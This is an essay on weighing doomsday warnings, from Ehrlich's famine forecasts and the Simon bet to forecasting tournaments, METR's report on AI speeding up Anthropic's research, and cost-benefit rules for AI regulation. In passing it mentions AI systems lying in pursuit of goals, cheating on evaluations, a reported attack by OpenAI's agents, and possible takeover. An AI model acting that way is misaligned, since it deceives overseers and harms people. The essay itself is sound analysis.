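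A reader in 1968 could have found good reasons for doubt. That year the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow gave a similar warning, and Time's *A State of Siege* reported that two well-informed officials disagreed. Addeke Boerma, who ran the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization, thought rich countries might soon have too much food. Robert McNamara, the new head of the World Bank, saw "every reason for hope". Farmers in Asia were already planting new high-yielding wheat and rice, a change known as the Green Revolution. By the second World Food Congress in 1970, according to Time, delegates were talking more about the problems of plenty than about shortage.

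Norman Borlaug, who had bred the wheat, took the danger of famine seriously, as Ehrlich did, but thought people could prevent it. In his Nobel lecture of 1970, reproduced on the Nobel Prize's *Norman Borlaug* page, he said that people would be guilty of "criminal negligence" if they permitted future famines. Ehrlich wrongly assumed that food production could not rise fast enough.

Other authors made the same mistake. World Socialist Movement's *Threat of Famine*, a 1968 review, describes a book by the brothers William and Paul Paddock, who saw no prospect of averting famines involving billions of people. Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms* says such warnings seemed plausible at the time. Snow, Ehrlich and the Paddocks relied on much the same assumption, so their warnings should count as little more than one failure in a base rate.

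Ehrlich's critics are not always careful about what he wrote. The Los Angeles Times' *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026) quotes the opening of *The Population Bomb* as placing the deaths in "the 1970s and 1980s". That wording comes from the revised edition, in which Ehrlich extended his forecast by ten years. The original text was also less certain in places than its prologue. In a passage quoted in *Left Needs Fact Checker*, on American Vision's partisan website, Ehrlich wrote that if the pessimists were right, massive famines would come "certainly by the early 1980's". He thought the evidence favoured the pessimists, but he allowed that the optimists might be right.

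The Free Press' *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong—but He Still Changed the World* adds that Ehrlich expected American life expectancy to fall to 42 years by 1980. That figure comes from *Eco-Catastrophe!*, a story about the near future that he published in 1969, so it was part of a scenario rather than a forecast. He did make a forecast, though a strange one, in 1971, when he said he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000, which implied a probability of about 50 per cent.

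When Ehrlich died in March 2026, the New York Times wrote that his predictions had proved "premature". The Los Angeles Times columnist reasonably asked which ones. The Ehrlichs had made a similar defence, admitting that their scenarios were "way off, especially in their timing", as quoted in an encyclopaedia article on *The Population Bomb*. Yet in *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) considered the book's basic message even more important than it had been forty years earlier. They could still be right that population growth causes serious problems, but famines in a later century would not make a forecast about the 1970s correct.

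Fear of overpopulation also did harm. According to the Los Angeles Times column, some countries paid health workers by the number of contraceptive devices they fitted, and population programmes sterilised millions of people, often under coercion. The programmes had several causes, and the fear was older than Ehrlich's book, but the book helped make it respectable.

### A bet on five metals

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to bet on whether raw materials would become scarcer. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, for a total of $1,000. Simon would pay any increase in the basket's inflation-adjusted price by 1990, and Ehrlich would pay any decrease. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the real price had fallen by more than half.

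Simon's forecast was correct, but ten years of metal prices are a weak test of either man's theory. Prices were high in 1980 after a decade of inflation and oil shocks, and a recession followed. In 1985 an international agreement that had propped up the price of tin collapsed. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later repeated the bet for other ten-year periods going back to 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won in about 61 per cent of them.

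The result should change a reader's mind only a little. Suppose she thinks the price would rise in 80 per cent of decades if Ehrlich's theory is true and in 40 per cent if Simon's is. The fall is then one third as probable under Ehrlich's theory as under Simon's (20 per cent against 60 per cent). If she began with equal confidence in the two theories, her confidence in Ehrlich's should drop from 50 to 25 per cent. A rise would have taken it to 67 per cent.

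The 61 per cent figure does not vindicate Ehrlich either, because metal prices can rise when industry is booming, and people can starve while metals are cheap. Each man wanted to bet on the measure that suited his own theory. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on 15 environmental trends, such as temperature and the area of tropical forest. Simon refused because the trends measured physical conditions and he wanted to bet on human welfare.

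### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Famous failures are a biased sample, because people remember them for being wrong. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (European Environment Agency, 2013), Hansen and Tickner tried to find out more systematically how often governments regulate a danger that turns out not to exist. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most of the cases came from a few books by critics of regulation.

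They counted a case as genuine only if regulators had acted, and if later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk was absent. High confidence meant a probability of 67 to 95 per cent. Their list of cases gives the following totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| People raised an alarm but no government regulated | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
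| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Saccharin gave rats bladder cancer, but through a process that does not seem to occur in people. The other genuine false alarms were about irradiated food, swine flu, and a maize disease that did less damage than expected in 1971.

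The swine flu case began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and three popular theories about influenza cycles suggested that an epidemic was due. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine, which caused some deaths, and the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner argue that the decision was not clearly unreasonable given what officials knew. An adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until signs of an epidemic were clearer, but the committee never properly discussed this.

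Only 4 of the 88 alleged false alarms, or 4.5 per cent, were confirmed as false alarms, but that figure depends heavily on the definition. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, for example, does not count because no government acted on it. False alarms make up 12.5 per cent of the 32 cases with a settled verdict of real or false. If every uncertain case and every alarm that led to no regulation also proved false, the total would be 47, or 53 per cent of the 88.

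Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner published an earlier version of the study as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Cox replied in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that they classed many uncertain risks as real although nobody had demonstrated any harm. He said they sometimes treated a deliberately cautious upper estimate as the true value, or an association as a cause. Hansen and Tickner admit that the sorting involves judgement, and they published the list so that others could repeat the sorting. Cox's objection makes the total of four less certain, but he didn't offer a better one.

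Even a perfect version of the study would not give a base rate for warnings in general. The study started from accusations of overreaction, so it left out undisputed warnings and most of those that everyone ignored. It is still good evidence against the claim that official alarms are nearly always false.

The record of earlier warnings is much less useful for judging claims about extinction. None of the 88 cases Hansen and Tickner reviewed was a forecast that everyone would die. Most involved limited harm, which researchers could often study by comparing exposed and unexposed people. Regulators could also change a rule later if they had been wrong. Hansen and Tickner class both ozone loss and global warming as real risks, but this does not confirm the most extreme forecasts about either.

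### Why survival is weak evidence

Extinction warnings are also subject to the selection effect that Tegmark and Bostrom noticed in the argument that the collider was safe. However dangerous the world has been, anyone reading a record of such warnings will find only warnings that did not come true, because extinction would have left no one to read it.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) called this selection effect the "anthropic shadow". Let P be the probability that a planet suffered some huge catastrophe, such as an enormous volcanic eruption, and Q the probability that observers exist there today even if it did. Then

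P(past catastrophe | observers exist) = PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ).

Suppose there are 1,000 planets, each with a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe (P) and, if it happens, a 10 per cent chance of still having observers afterwards (Q). Five hundred planets escape the catastrophe and still have observers, as do 50 of the 500 that suffer it. Only 50 of the 550 planets with observers, or 9 per cent, therefore have a catastrophe in their past. If scientists on all 550 treated their own histories as a fair sample, they would put the risk at 9 per cent on average, when it was really 50 per cent, and the error would be larger for a deadlier catastrophe.

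Some evidence is free of this effect. Craters on the Moon record how often large rocks strike this part of the solar system, and they would be there whether or not people had survived.

Philosophers disagree about how far survival counts as evidence of safety. John Leslie described a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, hears them all fire, and finds himself alive. He could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. Teruji Thomas argued more recently that the anthropic shadow does not bias estimates of risk as Ćirković and his colleagues claimed. On his view, people can treat their survival as evidence in the ordinary way, because they were more likely to survive if the world was safe.

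Suppose humanity has lived through ten possible causes of extinction. On an optimistic theory, each had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, so survival was 90 per cent likely. On a pessimistic theory, each had a 20 per cent chance, so survival was 11 per cent likely. If Leslie and Thomas are right, survival favours the optimistic theory by about 8 to 1. If people must first take their own existence for granted, the ratio is 1 to 1 and survival favours neither theory.

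This problem doesn't arise with most doomsday books. If Ehrlich's famines had happened, billions of people would have survived to record them, so his failed prediction counts fully against him. Even when a book warns of extinction, the selection effect at most removes one reason to disbelieve the warning and gives no reason to believe it.

### Warnings that people acted on

To judge whether a failed warning was self-defeating, a reader has to estimate what would have happened if people had ignored it.

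The Year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is the usual example. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many systems would read 2000 as 1900. Experts predicted widespread faults, and some popular authors predicted that power grids and banks would collapse. The US Department of Commerce estimated that the United States spent about $100 billion on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

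Some countries, including Italy, Russia and South Korea, did much less to prepare, and very little went wrong there either. Many small American businesses had done nothing, yet on the first working day of the year the government's Small Business Administration received only about 40 calls about computer problems, roughly the usual number. The economist John Quiggin used such comparisons in 2005 to argue that much of the spending had been unnecessary.

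The comparison is imperfect because countries that prepared late often depended less on computers and could use corrected software that companies elsewhere had already paid for. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten was surprised that small firms suffered so little harm, and another suggested that their suppliers had fixed the programs for them. The fault was certainly real, and it led a hospital laboratory in Sheffield to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women and give more than 150 of them wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

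The evidence suggests that repairs prevented many faults, that some of the money was wasted, and that the predictions of collapse were wrong. If civilisation had depended on those repairs, the places that made the fewest should have had serious trouble.

Every country shares the ozone layer, so none could serve as a comparison for what would have happened without the 1987 treaty on CFCs. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues used a computer model to simulate a world without the treaty, assuming that CFC production would have grown by 3 per cent a year. Compared with 1980, the simulated world had lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. By 2060 the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

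This is much stronger evidence than a campaigner's word that the treaty worked. Researchers had measured the chemistry in the laboratory and the stratosphere, and chlorine in the air stopped rising after governments restricted the gases. But the simulation assumes that CFC production would have grown without limit. Even without the treaty, governments would probably have acted by 2020, when a sixth of the ozone would have been gone. The treaty's true benefit is therefore probably smaller than the simulation implies, though still very large.

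"It worked because we acted" can excuse any failed warning, so a reader should check four things before accepting it:

- whether the author said beforehand that action could prevent the disaster;
- whether people took that action, early enough and on a large enough scale;
- whether places that did less suffered more;
- whether a mechanism with independent support predicts serious harm without the action.

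The ozone warning meets every condition except the third, which nobody could test. The Y2K warning meets the first two conditions and, for ordinary faults, the fourth, but it does badly on the third.

Ehrlich also used the excuse. According to the book-swapping website PaperBackSwap, he conceded that he had underestimated the Green Revolution but partly credited falling birth rates for the absence of great famines. This contradicts his own prologue, where he wrote that hundreds of millions would starve whatever anybody did. The timing does not fit either, since most of the people who needed food in the 1970s had already been born when his book appeared, and world population still grew by about 700 million during the decade.

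Readers may hear the same excuse about AI. If governments slow its development and no catastrophe follows, supporters can say the restrictions worked, and opponents can say there was never any danger. Each side could make its claim easier to check by writing down now what it expects to happen in companies or countries that ignore the restrictions.

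## How much weight expert forecasts deserve

A reader who can't check every step of a doomsday book's mechanism may want to rely on experts' probabilities. These forecasts deserve weight if the same experts, or people like them, have been right about similar questions. Few track records exist for questions that take decades to settle. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded research on forecasting, points out that many old long-range forecasts are too vague to score, and scoring others would require information nobody can now get.

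### Forecasts over twenty-five years

The best evidence comes from forecasts that specialists and well-educated generalists made in 1988 and 1997, some of which nobody could score until 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how the forecasts turned out. In both years the forecasters judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would break away.

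Tetlock and colleagues mainly used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (f − x)²,

where f is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons the specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. The specialists also raised fewer false alarms. When they put an event above 50 per cent, it failed to happen 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the others. On borders the specialists did no better than anyone else (0.097 against 0.092).

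Some people can therefore forecast some things 25 years ahead, but the study is small. Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997, including eleven. They spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues had picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they concede that a sceptic could call these easy questions from a quiet period. A follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, suggests that the questions were fairly easy and the forecasters unusually good. Specialists would have correctly ranked a country that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years above one that did not about 97 per cent of the time. But they knew which governments already had weapons programmes, and nobody has comparable knowledge about superintelligence.

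The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. The nuclear specialists' average estimate was 5 per cent, and the others' was 13 per cent. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had. Tetlock and colleagues call this a cautionary tale. In any year that humanity survives, a sceptic who puts the yearly risk of extinction at 0.1 per cent will likewise outscore an author who puts it at 10 per cent.

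These forecasts also illustrate a check that doesn't require waiting. If the risk in each year is f and stays the same, the risk over T years is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

The specialists' forecast of 5 per cent over ten years is about 0.5 per cent a year. At that rate the risk over a century is 40 per cent, which matches the average they gave. The others' 13 per cent over ten years would compound to 75 per cent over a century, but their average was 42 per cent. Their two forecasts could still be consistent, because averages across several people need not compound exactly and the yearly risk might fall. But an author who gives a high risk for this decade and a barely higher one for the century should explain why the yearly risk would fall.

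### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on nuclear weapons, AI, pandemics and climate. Superforecasters are people with proven records on short-range questions, usually ones that resolve within two years. Participants made forecasts, explained them, and could earn money by persuading others.

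The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and that of a catastrophe, whether or not it caused extinction, at 20 per cent. The median superforecaster gave 1 per cent for extinction and 9 per cent for catastrophe. The two groups disagreed most about AI. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and diseases, so part of the disagreement may come from how dangerous they think the world is in general.

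Neither group changed its views much after four months of discussion. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result is likely to embarrass them soon. It found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

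The format may also have been to blame. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement recalled hasty notes, anonymous teammates, and replies that came more than a week late. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project in which the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about that risk. The worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. A person who started at the sceptics' figure would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208 to reach the worried group's figure.

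Estimates of such small probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. According to a passage from the tournament report that one commenter quotes, members of the public estimated extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but thought it would be weaker among experts and superforecasters, which nobody had tested.

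By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test | 7.2% | 25% |
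| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more, and both overestimated progress in climate technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

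Accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so people could not use it, as they had hoped, to judge whose estimates of extinction to trust. The most and least worried participants had also largely agreed about the near future, so what happened could provide little evidence about which group was right.

### How fast AI has moved

Later forecasts have also mostly underestimated AI progress. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a member of LEAP, the institute's standing panel of forecasters, compared predictions with results over 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd found that superforecasters and the public did worst and AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen.

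Todd includes his own mistakes, such as his 2025 prediction that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94 per cent by September. Over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. One system seems to have done so in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet confirmed the proof. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

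Most forecasters were right, however, to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. A forecaster can therefore expect test scores to rise much too slowly and still be about right on how far those scores change ordinary life. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, although he wasn't kind to himself.

*AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, did better than most. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was in fact earning about $65 billion. Todd, citing the scenario's own team, says events overall have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, the world has fallen roughly two to five months behind the scenario in the 18 months since April 2025.

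FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*, from April 2026, is a more independent check. FutureSearch's forecasters had contributed estimates to the project and had expected its milestones to come later. FutureSearch admits that nobody can properly measure a story's accuracy, then lists parallels between the scenario and real events, some of them good. For example, in the scenario, training a model to write code also makes it a capable hacker, and Anthropic reported this of its model Claude Mythos Preview.

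Other parallels are too loose to count. In the story, an AI company sidelines individual employees who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch matches this with the US government's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. It also compares a model that the fictional company keeps to itself with Mythos, which Anthropic shared with about 40 organisations. A reader who matches events this loosely could find support for many different stories. FutureSearch does note that the story clearly missed on China, which had played only a small part so far.

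The scenario's forecasters also moved their dates in both directions. During 2025 Kokotajlo pushed his median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers back to 2029, and his co-author Eli Lifland pushed his to about 2032. In April 2026 both moved their dates about a year and a half earlier. Revising a forecast is better than refusing to, but swings of this size show that a single year from such a forecaster, without a range, gives readers very little information.

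### What METR's report changed

Another revision followed in November 2026, after METR had worked at Anthropic from August to October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, and called that estimate very uncertain too.

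The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's staff, in informal polls, rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence and also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

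In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about data they can't see from a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The report still changed several forecasters' views. Zvi quotes Lifland, whose median for an AI that can take over AI research fell from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo had put the chance of an acceleration like this one at only about 4 per cent. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the speed-up kept feeding on itself. She calls this extrapolation naive, and one measurement of a doubled rate can't show that the rate will double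 again.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi argues that the forecasters should have updated months earlier, because the companies had been saying the same thing. He is right if they could have predicted what METR would find, for the reason Carlsmith gave about predictable changes of mind. But METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times, so the report was news to them. They also had good reason to discount what companies say about their own products.

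### Speed is not catastrophe

None of these results shows whether a superintelligence would kill anyone, which is a separate premise with its own probability. If a reader thinks superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, and a 10 per cent chance of promptly causing a catastrophe if it does, she should put the risk of catastrophe in that period at 2 per cent. If she reads METR's report and raises the first figure to 50 per cent, her estimate of the risk rises to 5 per cent, although she has learned nothing about what a superintelligence would do. If she already thought superintelligence would almost certainly arrive this century, her estimate of the risk over the whole century should hardly change.

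Faster progress may also make disaster more likely, since people would have less time to find and correct faults. Paul Christiano, a long-standing AI safety researcher whose interview and lectures Zvi summarises, makes this point as part of his argument. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down, and thinks that pressing ahead at full speed has a 50 per cent chance of ending disastrously. He says the most obvious error in his past predictions was to expect slower progress. Other people's forecasts have also underestimated the speed of progress. This gives some support to his new, shorter timeline, but not to the 50 per cent figure, which depends on whether developers can control such a system.

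### Scoring an author and a sceptic by the same rule

People tend to remember an opponent's worst prediction and a friend's best one. To compare two people fairly, a reader should collect dated statements from similar sources over the same years, including the dull ones, and decide what would count as success before looking at the outcomes. She should also convert words into numbers the same way for both, for example by counting "I doubt it" as 25 per cent whether a sceptic or the author says it.

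For rare or surprising events the logarithmic score is more useful than the Brier score:

score = −ln(probability given to what happened).

Lower logarithmic scores are better, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. On the Olympiad gold medal, the Brier scores of the superforecasters and the experts are close (0.95 and 0.84), but their logarithmic scores are further apart (3.8 and 2.5). Over all four AI results in the table, the superforecasters' logarithmic scores average 2.6 and the experts' 1.6, while answering 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.7. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but all four stem from one surprise about language models, so the real ratio is much smaller.

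Yudkowsky's critics cite his early claim that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. It didn't, which counts against him. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, where lower is better, he scores 2.3 if he was 90 per cent sure, and a doubter who gave the claim a 10 per cent chance scores 0.1. Defenders can fairly say that the claim is old and isn't about AI, but they should then give old successes less weight too.

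Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who read a draft of the 2025 book, gives Yudkowsky much more credit. Around 2008, Aaronson thought worries about AI were comically premature. He now says Yudkowsky foresaw AI systems that lie in pursuit of a goal or cheat on evaluations, and companies that race each other and drop their safety promises. In the comments under his post, he compares complaints about Yudkowsky's errors to nitpicking Churchill's warnings about German rearmament. But Churchill is a persuasive example because he turned out to be right. Yudkowsky's errors should still count, since nobody yet knows whether his main forecast is correct.

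A forecaster's past errors matter most when the new forecast is about the same subject. In the draft Aaronson read, the AI releases self-copying nanotechnology that consumes the surface of the Earth within hours or days, and Aaronson suspects that the story leaves out practical obstacles. A writer who once expected nanotechnology too soon deserves less trust on that step than on how trained systems misbehave.

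The doubts that Alexander attributes to Pinker should face the same test. In 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome GPT-3's failures. If Alexander reports this correctly, Pinker was wrong on a point central to the dispute. In 2023 Pinker wrote of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." That is harder to score because he gave no measure or date. According to FutureSearch, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete was doubling every four months in early 2026, which is exponential, but test scores can't keep growing that way because they have a ceiling.

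In a passage of his open letter that Alexander quotes, Pinker mainly objects to treating intelligence as a quantity that can grow until it amounts to omniscience. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that a cruise ship is bigger than a person even though "big" is a vague word, and cites research in which a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI test scores. That is a good reply to the claim that machines have no general ability, but it does little to rebut the claim about experiments, which would limit how quickly even a brilliant machine could build weapons or factories. Alexander also has his own record at stake in the argument, because he helped to write *AI 2027*.

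### Which experts, and who becomes one

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy who has studied information technology for four decades, thinks people have been asking the wrong experts about AI. "Computer scientists often aren't good judges of the social and political implications of technology," he told Georgia Tech, his university. He published his case in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in late 2025. He argues that governments can regulate each use of AI through existing institutions, such as medical regulators for medical AI, and that a data centre could not take over anything without robots and its own power supply.

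Mueller is right that a doomsday argument covers more than one field, so a reader should check each premise with experts in the relevant field. People who train AI systems know most about what goals training produces. Security engineers know whether a company could contain a system that tried to get out, and students of government know how quickly states respond to a visible threat. The same rule applies to Mueller. His view of regulators comes from his own field, but he also makes the technical claims that AI does not act autonomously and that programmers can fix a machine that does something wrong. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 counts against the first claim. It also matters whether experts can learn that they were wrong. Security engineers find out when a system they thought safe gets hacked, but no expert has yet been able to check whether a forecast of human extinction was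 right.

Self-selection can distort a field's estimates even if every member is honest and competent. Suppose 100 of 1,000 computer scientists think AI could well destroy humanity. Half of them go into AI safety, as do 2 per cent of the other 900. The field then has 68 members, of whom 50, or 74 per cent, are worried, although only 10 per cent of computer scientists are. A survey of the field would mostly measure what people believed before they joined it. Companies that build AI have the opposite distortion, since people who expect disaster are less likely to work there, and employees have a financial reason to stay hopeful.

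The 2022 tournament shows signs of this selection. About 42 per cent of its experts, but only 9 per cent of its superforecasters, had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, which might have made them readier to accept arguments that humanity could go extinct, but nobody measured this. The worried members could also be right despite the selection, since some may have joined because of evidence they had already examined. A survey would be more informative if it drew people at random from a wider profession, paid them to study the arguments, and recorded their estimates before and after.

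Averaging the available estimates won't remove the problem, because the result depends on how the reader averages. The ordinary mean of the 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent from the institute's later project is about 10 per cent. Converting both figures to odds and taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product, gives about 1.7 per cent. Both results are far below the near-certainty of the 2025 book and far above the risk most people would accept from an aircraft. Since the method alone changes the answer sixfold, she should use such figures to check the estimate she built from the premises, and re-examine her reasons if the two differ widely.

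## Deciding what an unproven warning justifies

After working through a doomsday book's premises, a reader might give the catastrophe a probability of 1 per cent. She would then think the forecast almost certainly wrong, but she might still want governments to act on it. Homeowners buy fire insurance without proof that their houses will burn, and most of the houses never do. Whether to act depends on the strength of the evidence, but also on how bad the disaster would be, what we would give up by acting and how much good it would do. A critic who rejects action because the warning is "only speculation" ignores most of these considerations, as does an author who thinks the size of the danger is enough to justify it.

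### Why the stakes affect how much evidence is enough

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. A manufacturer needs to be much more confident that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

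If p is the probability that a danger is real, it makes sense to treat it as real when

p × cost of missing a real danger > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm.

If selling a poisoned batch would be 999 times as bad as destroying a safe one, the manufacturer should destroy the batch once the probability of poison exceeds 0.1 per cent. If shipping bad buckles costs the same as scrapping good ones, the threshold is 50 per cent.

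Rudner wondered how low the Manhattan Project's scientists had required the probability of an uncontrollable chain reaction to be before they went ahead, and whether they had consciously considered the question. Six years later, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that limit allowed for 6,900 expected deaths. Compton could use physics to estimate the probability, but not to decide whether the limit was acceptable.

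The philosopher Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that scientists take inductive risks, or risks of being wrong, long before they reach a verdict. One of her examples was dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Between 1978 and 1990, three groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours. Calling an unclear slide cancerous could lead to needless regulation, while calling it harmless could leave people exposed. A reader who relies on an expert's estimate should ask which mistake the expert was trying harder to avoid.

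Some philosophers reply that scientists need only report probabilities and can leave the decisions to others. Rudner answered that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is correct. His answer isn't convincing, because a person can be 70 per cent confident of rain without first accepting a theory about her own confidence. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, objects that the argument treats risk assessment as a series of decisions to reject or keep a default assumption, which he considers a poor model of the work. He defends value-neutral assessment.

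Douglas's slides suggest that complete neutrality may be impossible, but it is still a good aim when reading a doomsday book. An author who raises his probability of extinction because extinction would be terrible, and then multiplies that probability by the loss, counts the loss twice.

### What a measure is worth

A measure is worth taking if

p × s × L > C,

where p is the probability of the disaster, s the share of that risk the measure removes, L the loss and C the cost of the measure. If the risk is 1 per cent and the measure cuts it by a fifth, the measure is worth up to 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.2 per cent, of the loss.

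How much the measure is worth in money depends on the disaster. If the disaster would kill all 8 billion people, and the reader values each life at $1 million, less than a tenth of the figure American regulators use, the measure is worth up to $16 trillion. If the disaster would only cost the world a year's output, about $110 trillion, the limit is $220 billion. The reader should therefore calculate the value separately for extinction and for lesser disasters, each with its own probability, and add the results.

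Rearranging the rule shows that a measure is worth its cost when the probability of disaster is at least C ÷ (s × L). The figures in this table are invented.

| Measure | Cost, as a share of the loss | Share of the risk removed | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports of AI incidents | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Outside inspection of the most powerful systems | 0.001% | 5% | 0.02% |
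| Worldwide ban on building superintelligence | 2% | 50% | 4% |

On these figures, a reader who gives the disaster a 1 per cent chance should support the reports and inspections but oppose the ban. A reader who gives it a 10 per cent chance should support all three, even though she still thinks it probably won't happen. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't need near-certainty to justify their ban, and a critic who wants to refute it has to argue about the other quantities as well as show that they are overconfident.

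Their ban would delay any medicines that advanced AI might help discover, and governments would have to watch large collections of chips for as long as it lasted. If the military strikes in their proposal raised the probability of a nuclear war by one percentage point, and such a war were half as bad as extinction, the strikes would add an expected harm equal to 0.5 per cent of the harm of extinction.

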